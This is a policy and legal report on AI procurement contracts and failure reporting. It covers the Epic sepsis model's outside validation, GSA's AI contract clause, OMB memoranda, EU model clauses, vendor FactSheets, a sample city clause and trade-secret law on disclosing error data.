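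The rule was still in force in early December 2026. ONC had just finalised a large deregulation package, HTI-5. It takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The package revises five sets of conditions for vendors, and the contents list of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) does not include communications among them.

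However, HTI-5 ends a requirement for AI "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The cards gave hospitals standard information about a predictive tool, such as where its data came from. When ONC proposed the change, it said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Hospitals will keep the right to publish what they find out about an AI tool, but they will start with less information from the vendor.

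The rule is also limited to certified health software, according to ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022). A company that sells hospitals a separate AI tool without seeking certification can still write a gag clause into its contract.

### The test of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells health-record software to many of the largest US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but the model's workings were proprietary.

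In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their hospital's patients. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. For each stay, they compared the model's scores with whether the patient later met clinical criteria for sepsis. Patients met the criteria in 2,552 stays.

The researchers measured the model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

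According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) at an alert setting within Epic's recommended range, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. That is about 7,000 stays, of which 843, or roughly one in eight, involved sepsis. The model flagged a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

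One of the study's authors said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's results differed because it had defined sepsis differently, not because it had miscalculated. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the author called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects sepsis, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion without giving any useful warning.

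Michigan could discover this because it had both the scores that the model produced on its wards and the laboratory results, treatments and their timing for the same patients. The researchers could therefore choose a definition of sepsis that mattered to doctors and count only the warnings that came early enough. A hospital with only Epic's reported AUC could not have done either. The study came out after the federal rule, but the rule may not have made a difference, since a hospital can publish without the rule if its vendor doesn't object.

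Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how the company replaced the formula with a different type of model, trained it on each hospital's own data and adopted a clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address the main published criticisms, which suggests that outside testing influenced the redesign, though Epic may have had other reasons too.

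The new version is better but far from reliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems:

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

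These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, that excluded 30% of sepsis cases. The score at which the model caught 60% of the remaining cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's settings. Epic's own AUC for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, is close to what the outside researchers found, but Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as the source for it.

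In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study was published, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version and 95 had moved to the second.

### How common such clauses are in AI contracts

No reliable count of publication bans in AI contracts seems to exist. ConductAtlas labels Luma AI's clause "common", citing 281 of 352 platforms, but its category is so broad that it includes a dating app's rule against displaying phone numbers. Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools in 2026 and counted clauses on copyright, disputes and changes to the terms, but not bans on publishing results. Most of these providers can change their terms at any time, so a customer that is allowed to publish results today might not be next year.

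Contracts vary widely. OpenAI's services agreement contains the other three kinds of clause but no explicit ban on benchmarks. AWS permits benchmarking, but a customer that publishes a test must include enough detail for others to repeat it and must let AWS test the customer's own products and publish the results. The effect of vaguer terms is harder to measure, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared several platforms and found that security researchers, social scientists and psychologists could not always tell whether the terms allowed legitimate research.

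### The vendors' reasons

Vendors argue that bad tests mislead buyers, and the sepsis case gives them some support. Outside tests of Epic's first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Anyone who read only one of those studies could have misjudged how the model would perform elsewhere. But it was important for hospitals to know about the variation, and they learned of it only because several teams published. A ban on publishing would have left them with only Epic's figures. AWS's requirement to disclose the test method deals with bad tests more directly, since others can repeat the test and find the mistake.

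The security argument is stronger, but it justifies withholding fewer kinds of results. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards can help attackers, so a developer has good reason to want time to fix the weakness before anyone publishes it. An error rate for payslip summaries is almost no use to attackers. A ban on testing safeguards can also backfire, because it deters honest testers more than criminals. Some developers therefore offer safe harbours, which are promises not to act against people who test in good faith.

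Vendors also worry that a rival could run a slanted test for its own advertising or use a model's answers to train a copy. False advertising law covers dishonest comparisons. OpenAI's agreement already has a separate clause against using outputs to build competing models, and a published error rate would be of little help in building one. A vendor could restrict publication by competitors and leave ordinary customers free to report what went wrong.

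## What public buyers write into AI contracts

Most customers accept the supplier's terms, but a large government can write its own and refuse to buy from companies that reject them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for US federal agencies, did this in 2026 with clause 552.239-7001. The clause mainly protects the government's data, but it also affects what an agency can learn when a model fails.

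### The GSA clause from March to October

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026, and it applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. GSA had planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, that spring. It delayed the addition when suppliers asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. On 17 June, GSA published a revised draft limited to large language models (LLMs) and took comments until 3 August.

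The clause took effect on 19 October, though it is not yet a formal regulation. GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published purchasing rules before amending them. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may also add the clause to existing contracts. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as a future step.

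The two drafts differed on most of the terms that matter for failure data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the drafts in detail.

| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owns all inputs and outputs, including logs and metadata, but not purely technical data such as processing times | The same, but the contractor keeps its own background material |
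| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents, and any known breach of the clause |
| Precedence | The clause overrides the commercial terms of the contractor and its suppliers | The clause overrides the contractor's commercial terms |
| Flow-down to other companies | The contractor answers for its suppliers' compliance | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, or written assurances from them |
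| "Eyes off" handling | Staff may read government data only if strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident | Automated controls stop staff from reading the data in normal operation |
| Trade secrets | No exception to the duty to supply documentation | The contractor need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause still overrides commercial terms, including online terms that users accept by clicking. The government still owns its inputs and outputs, but the definition of outputs now excludes more technical information and the contractor's own material. Contractors must report only "material" violations of the clause within 72 hours. Wiley's list of changes does not include the notice of security incidents or the trade-secret exception.

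Under OpenAI's standard agreement, the customer owns the outputs but has no right to see the metadata. Under GSA's drafts, the agency also owns the logs and metadata, and the contractor must let the agency export its data in a machine-readable format. The March draft also required a summary of the steps between input and output, including which model handled the request and which sources it used. If the benefits agency in the payslip case were a federal agency, it could use that summary to find out which model misread the wage, without relying on the integrator's goodwill.

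The government would have to export the logs before the contractor deletes them. The drafts set only one minimum retention period, which is 90 days after a security incident. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data unless the contracting officer directs otherwise.

The 72-hour notice would not normally cover a wrong answer, such as a misread payslip, because GSA took its definition of an incident from a federal information-security law. That definition covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and breaches of security rules.

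Another term comes closer to requiring contractors to report failures. In all three versions, the contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that makes outputs less truthful, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. In both drafts, the notice must describe the change, how the contractor evaluated it and any new limitations. This is clearer than OpenAI's agreement, which leaves open whether a loss of accuracy requires notice. But GSA requires notice only of changes, so the contractor never has to report a fault that was in the product from the first day.

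The agency can also look for faults itself. GSA kept the government's right to run automated tests of the model for truthfulness, safety and bias. The March draft added a requirement that the contractor make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new models for 30 days before a replacement, or 15 days for a minor version. An agency could use that time to run the same 500 payslips through both.

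Both drafts let the government ask for existing documentation on known limitations and performance metrics. From June, however, a contractor could refuse to hand over anything it considered a trade secret, which broadly means information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A contractor could try to use this exception to withhold a table of error rates, which would be much more useful than source code or model weights to an agency trying to find out how often a tool misreads payslips.

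### What industry comments changed

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, was among the most detailed. The Coalition represents companies that sell to the federal government and would have to pay for compliance, so it had a clear interest in lighter requirements.

The final text matches several of the Coalition's requests. The Coalition wanted the 72-hour reporting duty to cover only serious breaches of the clause, and GSA limited it to material ones. It also argued that no model could meet an absolute duty to be truthful, and GSA now asks for "reasonable efforts". The June draft left each contracting officer to set a cap on what a contractor pays if the government has to shut a system down. The Coalition wanted a standard cap, and GSA set one at 25% of the affected order.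 GSA also extended protection to material that contractors develop independently after the contract begins.

The most important change for failure data is that GSA narrowed who has to comply. The June draft assigned duties to companies based on four roles, so a developer could have duties even if it never handled government data. The Coalition objected that the major model providers use standard, non-negotiable terms and don't give individual customers written assurances. The chipmaker Nvidia, quoted by Will, argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA dropped the roles, and the clause now flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

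This is a sensible way to protect the data, but it can leave out the company best able to explain a failure. When an integrator buys a model through a cloud host, the developer may never receive the prompts. In the payslip case, the clause would bind the integrator and the host, but the developer might owe the agency nothing. The integrator could pass on a question about the model, but the developer would not have to answer.

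The Coalition also asked GSA to limit the seven-day notice to changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. It argued that a contractor often learns about a change to someone else's model only from published release notes. The objection is fair, because an integrator can't report what it doesn't know. But if the developer has no duty to inform the integrator, this limit leaves the agency without a warning as well.

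### Eyes-off rules and failures that nobody sees

Eyes-off rules keep strangers from reading the housing applicant's payslips, but they also make it harder for a developer to discover that its model misread one. The June draft required audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log could show that a caseworker requested a summary on 8 September and that the model answered, but it would not contain the wrong income figure.

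The drafts also restrict feedback that includes government data and confidential information. A contractor may use it to perform that contract but not to improve its system. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that this would stop a contractor from fixing a defect in its commercial product if it had found the defect automatically while serving the government, even if the fix contained no government data.

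The Coalition reads that rule more broadly than it is worded. A note that "the software drops the line stating the pay period" contains no payslip and probably nothing confidential. But GSA's drafts count logs, metadata and even anonymised data as government data, and they separately bar contractors from using government data to improve a model for other customers. A cautious contractor might decide that it could not use an agency's error logs at all.

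The Coalition wanted GSA to delete the feedback rule, or at least to let contractors use aggregated, de-identified feedback for general improvement unless the customer opted out. Repairing faults doesn't require such a broad permission, and GSA could let contractors use descriptions of failures only to correct those failures. A contracting officer could already authorise this in writing under the March draft, but only if someone thought to request it.

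The final clause eases part of the problem by allowing companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance to access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Support staff could therefore read a faulty summary to fix it for the agency.

However, GSA also defined a new term, "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works, including its workloads. This could be a problem for anyone calculating an error rate, because the denominator, the number of requests an agency makes each month, is also a measure of its workload. A contractor that treats this number as protected could tell others that errors had occurred but not how common they were.

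The March draft did not stop agencies from reporting faults themselves. It required contractors to provide a channel for operational concerns that did not count as incidents, and the government could share its own test results to help with repairs. An agency that found the payslip error could send the integrator an invented payslip that triggered the same error, with written permission to use it for any customer. No applicant's data would leave the agency's control. But someone at the agency would have to notice the error first, which is unlikely if it is rare.

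### M-25-22 and the EU's model clauses

GSA's clause supplements government-wide instructions on buying AI, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-22. The memorandum sets out what federal contracts must achieve and leaves most of the wording to each agency. Contracts must prohibit suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. They must also let the agency test and monitor the system while it is in use, and require the supplier to give notice before adding new AI features.

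Agencies need this access to comply with a companion memorandum, M-25-21, which requires them to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's access to public benefits, before using them and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Suppliers were still citing both memoranda as current policy in August 2026. Neither sets a standard format for failure data, so two agencies that buy the same tool could receive incompatible records.

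Public buyers can choose to attach the EU's model contractual clauses to a contract. A network of public buyers and experts hosted by the European Commission published an updated edition in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses cover only matters specific to AI, so the buyer still needs a main contract for payment, liability and intellectual property.

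Under the high-risk version, the supplier provides technical documentation with the system, and the system must be able to log events automatically. If the supplier has reason to think the system does not meet the agreed requirements, it must correct the problem and inform the buyer. Accuracy is one of those requirements, so this duty could cover a fault first found at another customer.

The EU clauses also require the supplier to help the buyer explain individual results, including the main factors behind a result and what would have had to be different for the system to reach another one. Under these clauses, the agency in the payslip case could ask the integrator why the tool got the income wrong. Under GSA's clause, the agency could get the logs more easily but would have to interpret them itself.

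| Source of the duty | Who receives it | What they receive | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Contracting officer | Notice of a change that degrades performance, truthfulness or safeguards | Within seven days of identifying it | Description of the change, its evaluation and new limitations (drafts) |
| GSA clause (drafts) | Contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | Within 72 hours, then daily updates to the officer | Notice and an online form |
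| GSA clause (drafts) | Agency | Its inputs, outputs and interaction history | When it exports them | Machine-readable files |
| M-25-22 | Agency | Whatever it needs to test and monitor the system | While the system is in use | For each contract to define |
| EU clauses, high-risk version | Public buyer | Technical documentation and instructions | On delivery, with later updates | Written documents |
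| EU clauses, high-risk version | Public buyer | Notice that the system falls short, and the correction | When the supplier has reason to think so | No set form |
| EU clauses, high-risk version | Public buyer, for the person affected | Reasons for an individual result | On request | An explanation of the main factors |

None of these terms requires a supplier to report regularly how many errors it knows about and how many times the system was used. The GSA clause comes closest to giving the buyer the data for such a count, but the agency would have to find the errors itself.

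### What vendors tell cities before a sale

Public bodies have long bought systems they know little about. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman reported on open-records requests to 42 US agencies about predictive programs used in fields such as policing and child welfare. The agencies consistently lacked basic information about the programs, such as the data behind them and the inputs they used. Often they had no records to release, because they had never created them or obtained them from the vendor. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that this was a bigger obstacle than companies' claims of trade secrecy. Open-records laws cover only what an agency holds, so the terms of the purchase matter to outsiders as well as to the agency.

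The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, tried to fill this gap with a standard form called the AI FactSheet. The form asks vendors 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 600 public bodies now belong to the coalition, which keeps a searchable registry of completed forms.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how well the form works. They collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 on several subjects, using a published scale for public-sector transparency.

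The vendors were much better at describing what their products were for than how well they worked. Sixteen of the 39 forms earned the top score on intended use and its limits, while 22 received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

In 21 forms, the vendor gave no performance results, although 18 of these forms mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a number without the information needed to interpret it. For example, "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" leaves out the number and difficulty of the test cases. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test.

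The vendors gave several reasons for disclosing so little. Some treated the form as advertising, which makes sense because a customer may first hear of a product through the registry. Others feared that competitors would use public-records laws to read their answers. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Another said of the company's methods, "that's our edge." Many vendors also build on another company's model and couldn't answer the question about training data because they don't know what data that model was trained on.

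Some buyers didn't want technical detail either. A finance specialist in a small city said they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. Other officials wanted more information about training data and bias, but both sides acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers.

The scores measure what vendors wrote on the form, and a vendor may tell a customer more in private. The sample is also small and limited to vendors willing to take part. Kuehnert and colleagues found that some agencies used vague answers as a starting point for better questions, and they recommend using the form this way instead of as proof of quality. Even a perfect FactSheet would have limited use in investigating failures, because the vendor fills it in before the city has used the product. The city also needs the vendor to have a continuing duty to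 report after the purchase.

### A clause that would give a city failure data

The sample clause below would create such a duty. It draws on the GSA and EU terms but focuses on wrong results, and a city's lawyers would have to adapt it to local law.

> (a) The Supplier shall keep a record of each use for six months, under a reference number that the City can match to its own file. The record shall include the output, the model version, the time, any error or safety flag, everything the Supplier's software added to the City's documents and a note of anything it left out.
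>
> (b) The Supplier shall give the City these records in a machine-readable format within five working days of being asked. Each month it shall report the number of uses and known failures by model version, and break down the failures by how they were discovered.
>
> (c) A failure is a materially wrong output or action, whether or not it caused harm or involved a breach of security.
>
> (d) If the Supplier learns of a failure elsewhere that could affect the City, it shall describe the failure to the City within seven days, without naming other customers.
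>
> (e) The City may share or publish failure counts and descriptions that contain no personal data, source code, model weights or methods for defeating safeguards. The Supplier may use them to correct faults for any customer.
>
> (f) These terms override the Supplier's other terms. The Supplier shall obtain what it needs from its own suppliers to meet them, or tell the City before signing what it cannot obtain.

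In paragraph (a), "six months" leaves time for an appeal like the one in the payslip case. A city whose appeals take longer should ask for a longer period. "Everything its software added" covers the text that the city never sees. The "note of anything it left out" would show whether the software cut off the line stating the pay period. The "reference number" lets the city match these records to its own case file, which holds the payslips.

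Paragraph (b) specifies a "machine-readable format" because searching 12,000 screenshots for a pattern is impractical. "Five working days" is short enough for the data to be useful in an appeal. "The number of uses" supplies the denominator for an error rate, and the breakdown "by model version" shows whether an update made performance worse. Recording "how each failure came to light" separates errors found in random checks from those found through complaints, because only the random checks can support an estimate of the true error rate.

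The definition in paragraph (c) is the most important part of the clause. "Materially wrong" excludes typing errors but includes a misread wage. "Or action" covers agents, which may send the wrong email without producing a wrong answer. "Whether or not it caused harm" includes near misses, such as a bad summary that a caseworker corrects in time. The reference to "a breach of security" stops the supplier from reporting only the kind of incident that GSA's 72-hour notice covers.

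Paragraph (d) would give the city the warning that standard terms omit. It begins "if the Supplier learns" because an integrator can't report what its developer doesn't tell it. The supplier wouldn't have to report faults in features that the city doesn't use, because the paragraph covers only those that "could affect the City". The words "without naming other customers" protect those customers' confidential information.

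Under the first sentence of paragraph (e), the supplier cannot stop the city from publishing an error rate or warning its neighbours. The exceptions protect applicants, the most valuable parts of the product and other users' security. They do not cover trade secrets in general, because a supplier could use such a broad exception to withhold the error rate itself. The second sentence lets the supplier use the city's findings to repair the product for everyone, which avoids the problem with GSA's feedback rule.

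Paragraph (f) begins by overriding the supplier's online terms, which might otherwise contradict the clause. It then requires the supplier to "obtain what it needs from its own suppliers", a flow-down clause that passes the city's terms along the supply chain. An integrator that rents its model may fail to get the model's provider to accept those terms, so the final words at least require the integrator to tell the city "before signing", while the city can still choose another product.

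### Why small buyers rarely get such terms

A small city has little bargaining power. If federal contractors can't persuade the major developers to change their terms, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement maintains, a local integrator selling to a town of 20,000 people is unlikely to do better. The developers will negotiate with large enough customers, so calling their terms "non-negotiable" is an exaggeration. OpenAI, for example, agreed to a special edition of its services agreement for federal buyers. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

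Even if a small city gets these terms, it may be unable to use the data. Someone has to read the monthly reports, check a sample of summaries against the original documents and know when a supplier's explanation doesn't make sense. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, agencies often rely instead on security certifications as a rough guide to a vendor's practices. These certifications don't show how often a model gets an answer wrong.

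Rare faults are also harder for a small buyer to spot. A town that uses the payslip tool 200 times a month would see a one-in-10,000 error about once every four years, so even good logs of its own use will almost never reveal a pattern.

Buying together would help cities. A group of them could negotiate one clause, require every supplier to report in the same format so that the records could be combined, and share the cost of an analyst. The GovAI Coalition already has the members for this, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that it help governments share their purchasing experiences. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposed a similar arrangement at the federal level, in which GSA would negotiate directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that had accepted its terms. The proposal was meant to spare contractors that work, but cities might benefit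 too. US law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA's schedules, and the March draft's definition of "Government" was broad enough to include such buyers.

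## Trade-secret claims over failure data and what overrides them

A supplier that doesn't want to hand over failure data can claim it is a trade secret. Under GSA's June draft, the contractor's claim would have been enough, but a court would apply a legal test, and many records of an AI system's failures would meet only part of it. Even if the claim is valid, some laws require companies to disclose trade secrets to the authorities or the public.

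### The legal test

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over the misuse of a trade secret. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers all types of business and technical information, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Until 2016, this second condition referred to "the public" rather than to people who could profit from the information. Under the current wording, a fault that every rival knows about is not a secret, even if customers don't know about it.

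The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, lists three elements of a trade secret: actual secrecy, reasonable measures to protect it, and value that comes from the secrecy. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the Trade Secrets Directive, has the same three, but its preamble describes value more broadly. Information can qualify if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests", which might include sales lost because the disclosure embarrassed the company. The preamble also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality. It doesn't settle whether a company has such an interest in hiding a fault from the people it harms, and a court could decide that the company has none.

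Neither law stops people from discovering the same facts for themselves. The benefits agency that checked 500 payslip summaries and found ten wrong took no trade secret from the developer. But under the EU directive, a valid contract can remove the freedom to learn a secret by testing a product, so clauses that restrict testing can also strengthen a trade-secret claim.

### Four records of one fault

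Suppose the developer of the payslip model has logs from all 500 agencies that use it and investigates why the model confuses weekly and monthly pay. The developer now has a count of failures, an account of one incident, the raw logs and a diagnosis of the cause. The three elements of a trade secret apply differently to each.

| Record | Actually secret? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable steps? | Strength of the claim |
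|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count: 100 errors in 1,000,000 uses | Yes, as each agency knows only its own errors | Hardly, though the number of uses reveals sales | Yes, if few staff can see it | Weak for the error rate, stronger for the number of uses |
| Narrative: how an applicant lost housing money | Partly, as the applicant and the agency know the main facts | Only where it describes the product's design | Not for facts the applicant is free to repeat | Weak, except for technical passages |
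| Raw logs | Mostly | Yes, as a large collection of real requests | Yes, if the developer limits access | Strong for the collection, but some of the secrets are other companies' |
| Diagnosis: why the model erred and which repairs worked | Yes | Yes, as a rival could skip the same research | Yes, if the developer shares it only in confidence | Strong |

Most disputes would be about value, because developers can meet the other two elements with access controls and confidentiality clauses. A rival could use the error count to win customers, but its engineers would learn little from it. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished these two kinds of loss in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data. A company loses a trade secret if competitors use its data to improve their own products. If the data reveals "harmful side effects" and customers stop buying, the company loses money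 because its product is worth less to them, and that loss "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret."

That passage is a footnote about when the government owes compensation. It doesn't interpret the 2016 Act, so a court could decline to apply it to an error count. But its reasoning fits the Act well, because both laws protect an advantage over competitors. A developer worried about revealing its sales could publish an error rate, such as one in 10,000, and give the number of uses as a range.

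It is hard to determine who owns the trade secrets in raw logs. The payslips in them came from the agency, and the instructions accompanying the payslips may be the integrator's secret. US law gives the claim to whoever has title to the information or a licence to it, while the EU directive gives it to whoever lawfully controls the information. A developer that stores the logs might therefore have a better claim in the EU than in the United States.

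### Negative know-how

Negative know-how is knowledge of what doesn't work. It is the best ground for protecting failure data, because a rival that learns an approach failed can avoid paying to try it. The US and EU definitions of a trade secret don't mention negative know-how, but both are broad enough to include it. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US states' laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

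Knowledge of what failed can be valuable, as Monsanto's pesticide business shows. Monsanto tested 10,000 chemicals for each one it brought to market, while the average pesticide company tested 20,000. Development took between 14 and 22 years. A list of the 9,999 rejected chemicals, with the reasons each was rejected, could have saved a competitor a great deal of money.

An AI developer can gain similar knowledge while fixing a fault. Suppose it tries to fix the payslip error with extra training examples, then with a new instruction, and finally with a separate program that checks the pay period. The first two attempts make the model worse at reading invoices. A rival with a record of these attempts could skip the first two and start with the checking program.

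But the agencies only need to know that the model may misread weekly wages, which documents are affected, and since when. A warning with those facts keeps the failed repairs, the costly part of the research, secret.

A symptom is harder to separate from a trade secret when it reveals part of the design. If errors appear only in documents over a certain length, rivals can infer from a warning about them roughly how much text the software passes to the model. But they could often learn this by using the product, and information that others can readily find out does not qualify as a trade secret.

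### The case for secrecy and the replies

Besides negative know-how, developers can argue that disclosing failure data would help attackers and expose customers' secrets in the logs. They can also argue that disclosure discourages candour. This last argument deserves more attention because it concerns whether the records will exist at all. Engineers who expect a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer to read their notes may write less, and their company may define failure narrowly or stop looking for faults.

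US courts took a version of this concern seriously for decades. A 1974 ruling on public-records requests let agencies withhold business information if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. In 1992 a federal appeals court gave extra protection to information that companies provided voluntarily. The distinction between voluntary and required disclosure makes sense for AI too, because the law can require companies to report what they might stop volunteering if it were published, but it is much harder to make them investigate thoroughly.

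Most of these concerns justify limits on how a company discloses failures, but few justify withholding them entirely. Aggregate counts reveal no customer's secrets. A developer can delay publishing details that would help attackers, and it can file a sensitive diagnosis with a regulator in confidence. Trade secrecy also loses value over time if a developer replaces the model every few months.

Each of these methods has a drawback. An agency can't tell from an aggregate count which payslips to recheck. If the developer waited 90 days before warning anyone about the payslip error, the 500 agencies would receive about 300 more wrong summaries. It would be better to warn customers at once and hold back only the technical detail. Confidential filing leaves everyone else relying on the regulator's judgement. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court noted that publishing safety data lets the public check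 the regulator's decisions and judge the risks of their own use of a product.

### Disclosure as a condition of approval

A trade-secret claim does not override a law that requires disclosure. The EU Trade Secrets Directive explicitly preserves any rule that requires companies to reveal trade secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. In the United States, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* is the leading case on the limits of such rules.

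US law requires companies to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test results before selling it. In 1978 Congress opened the health, safety and environmental data to the public, even where this revealed trade secrets. It generally kept manufacturing processes and details of some inert ingredients confidential, and it barred the EPA from giving the data to multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data, argued that the government was taking its property without compensation.

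The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, but it decided the case on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over each set of data:

- For data submitted after September 1978, there was no taking. Monsanto knew the terms and chose to seek registration.
- For trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, disclosure could be a taking, because the law then in force had guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the disclosure.
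- For data submitted before October 1972, there was no taking, because the government had made no express promise. Justice O'Connor disagreed about publishing this data, which she thought companies had good reason to expect would stay secret.

A legislature that wants to publish AI failure reports should therefore say so before companies start filing them, since an early promise of confidentiality could be expensive to reverse. In a UC Davis Law Review article, the legal scholar Kapczynski argues from such cases that lawmakers can make disclosure a condition of taking part in a market whenever the information helps explain what a product is. Her examples include companies' secret data about their products' risks.

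Without such a law, *Monsanto* doesn't give anyone a right to failure data. Monsanto needed a registration to sell its pesticides in the United States, but a company can generally sell a payslip tool there without a regulator's approval. For now, the nearest equivalent is a public buyer's contract.

### Requests for a regulator's files

Once a public body holds failure data, outsiders can ask for it under public-records laws. Companies then object, and the outcome depends heavily on which law applies.

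*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. After a two-day trial, a district court found the predicted harm to competition speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocery trade group, appealed instead.

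The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the grocers in June 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner need not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

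This makes it easier for a developer to keep error rates from the public, because requesters can no longer defeat the exemption by arguing that embarrassment is not competitive harm. But agencies can prevent this by telling the company beforehand that they will publish the information, which is then no longer confidential, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. The exemption also covers only information that the government obtained from someone else, so it probably would not apply to a federal agency's own check of 500 summaries.

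EU law requires more of a company that objects to disclosure. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU market, decided to release a clinical study report that PTC Therapeutics had submitted to get a medicine approved. A competitor had requested the report, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. The EMA had redacted some passages, but PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential.

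PTC lost its final appeal in January 2020. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the EMA may presume that a type of document is confidential but does not have to. Before the agency decides, a company that objects must identify the passages concerned and explain specifically how releasing them would harm its commercial interests. A general warning that others might misuse the data is not enough.

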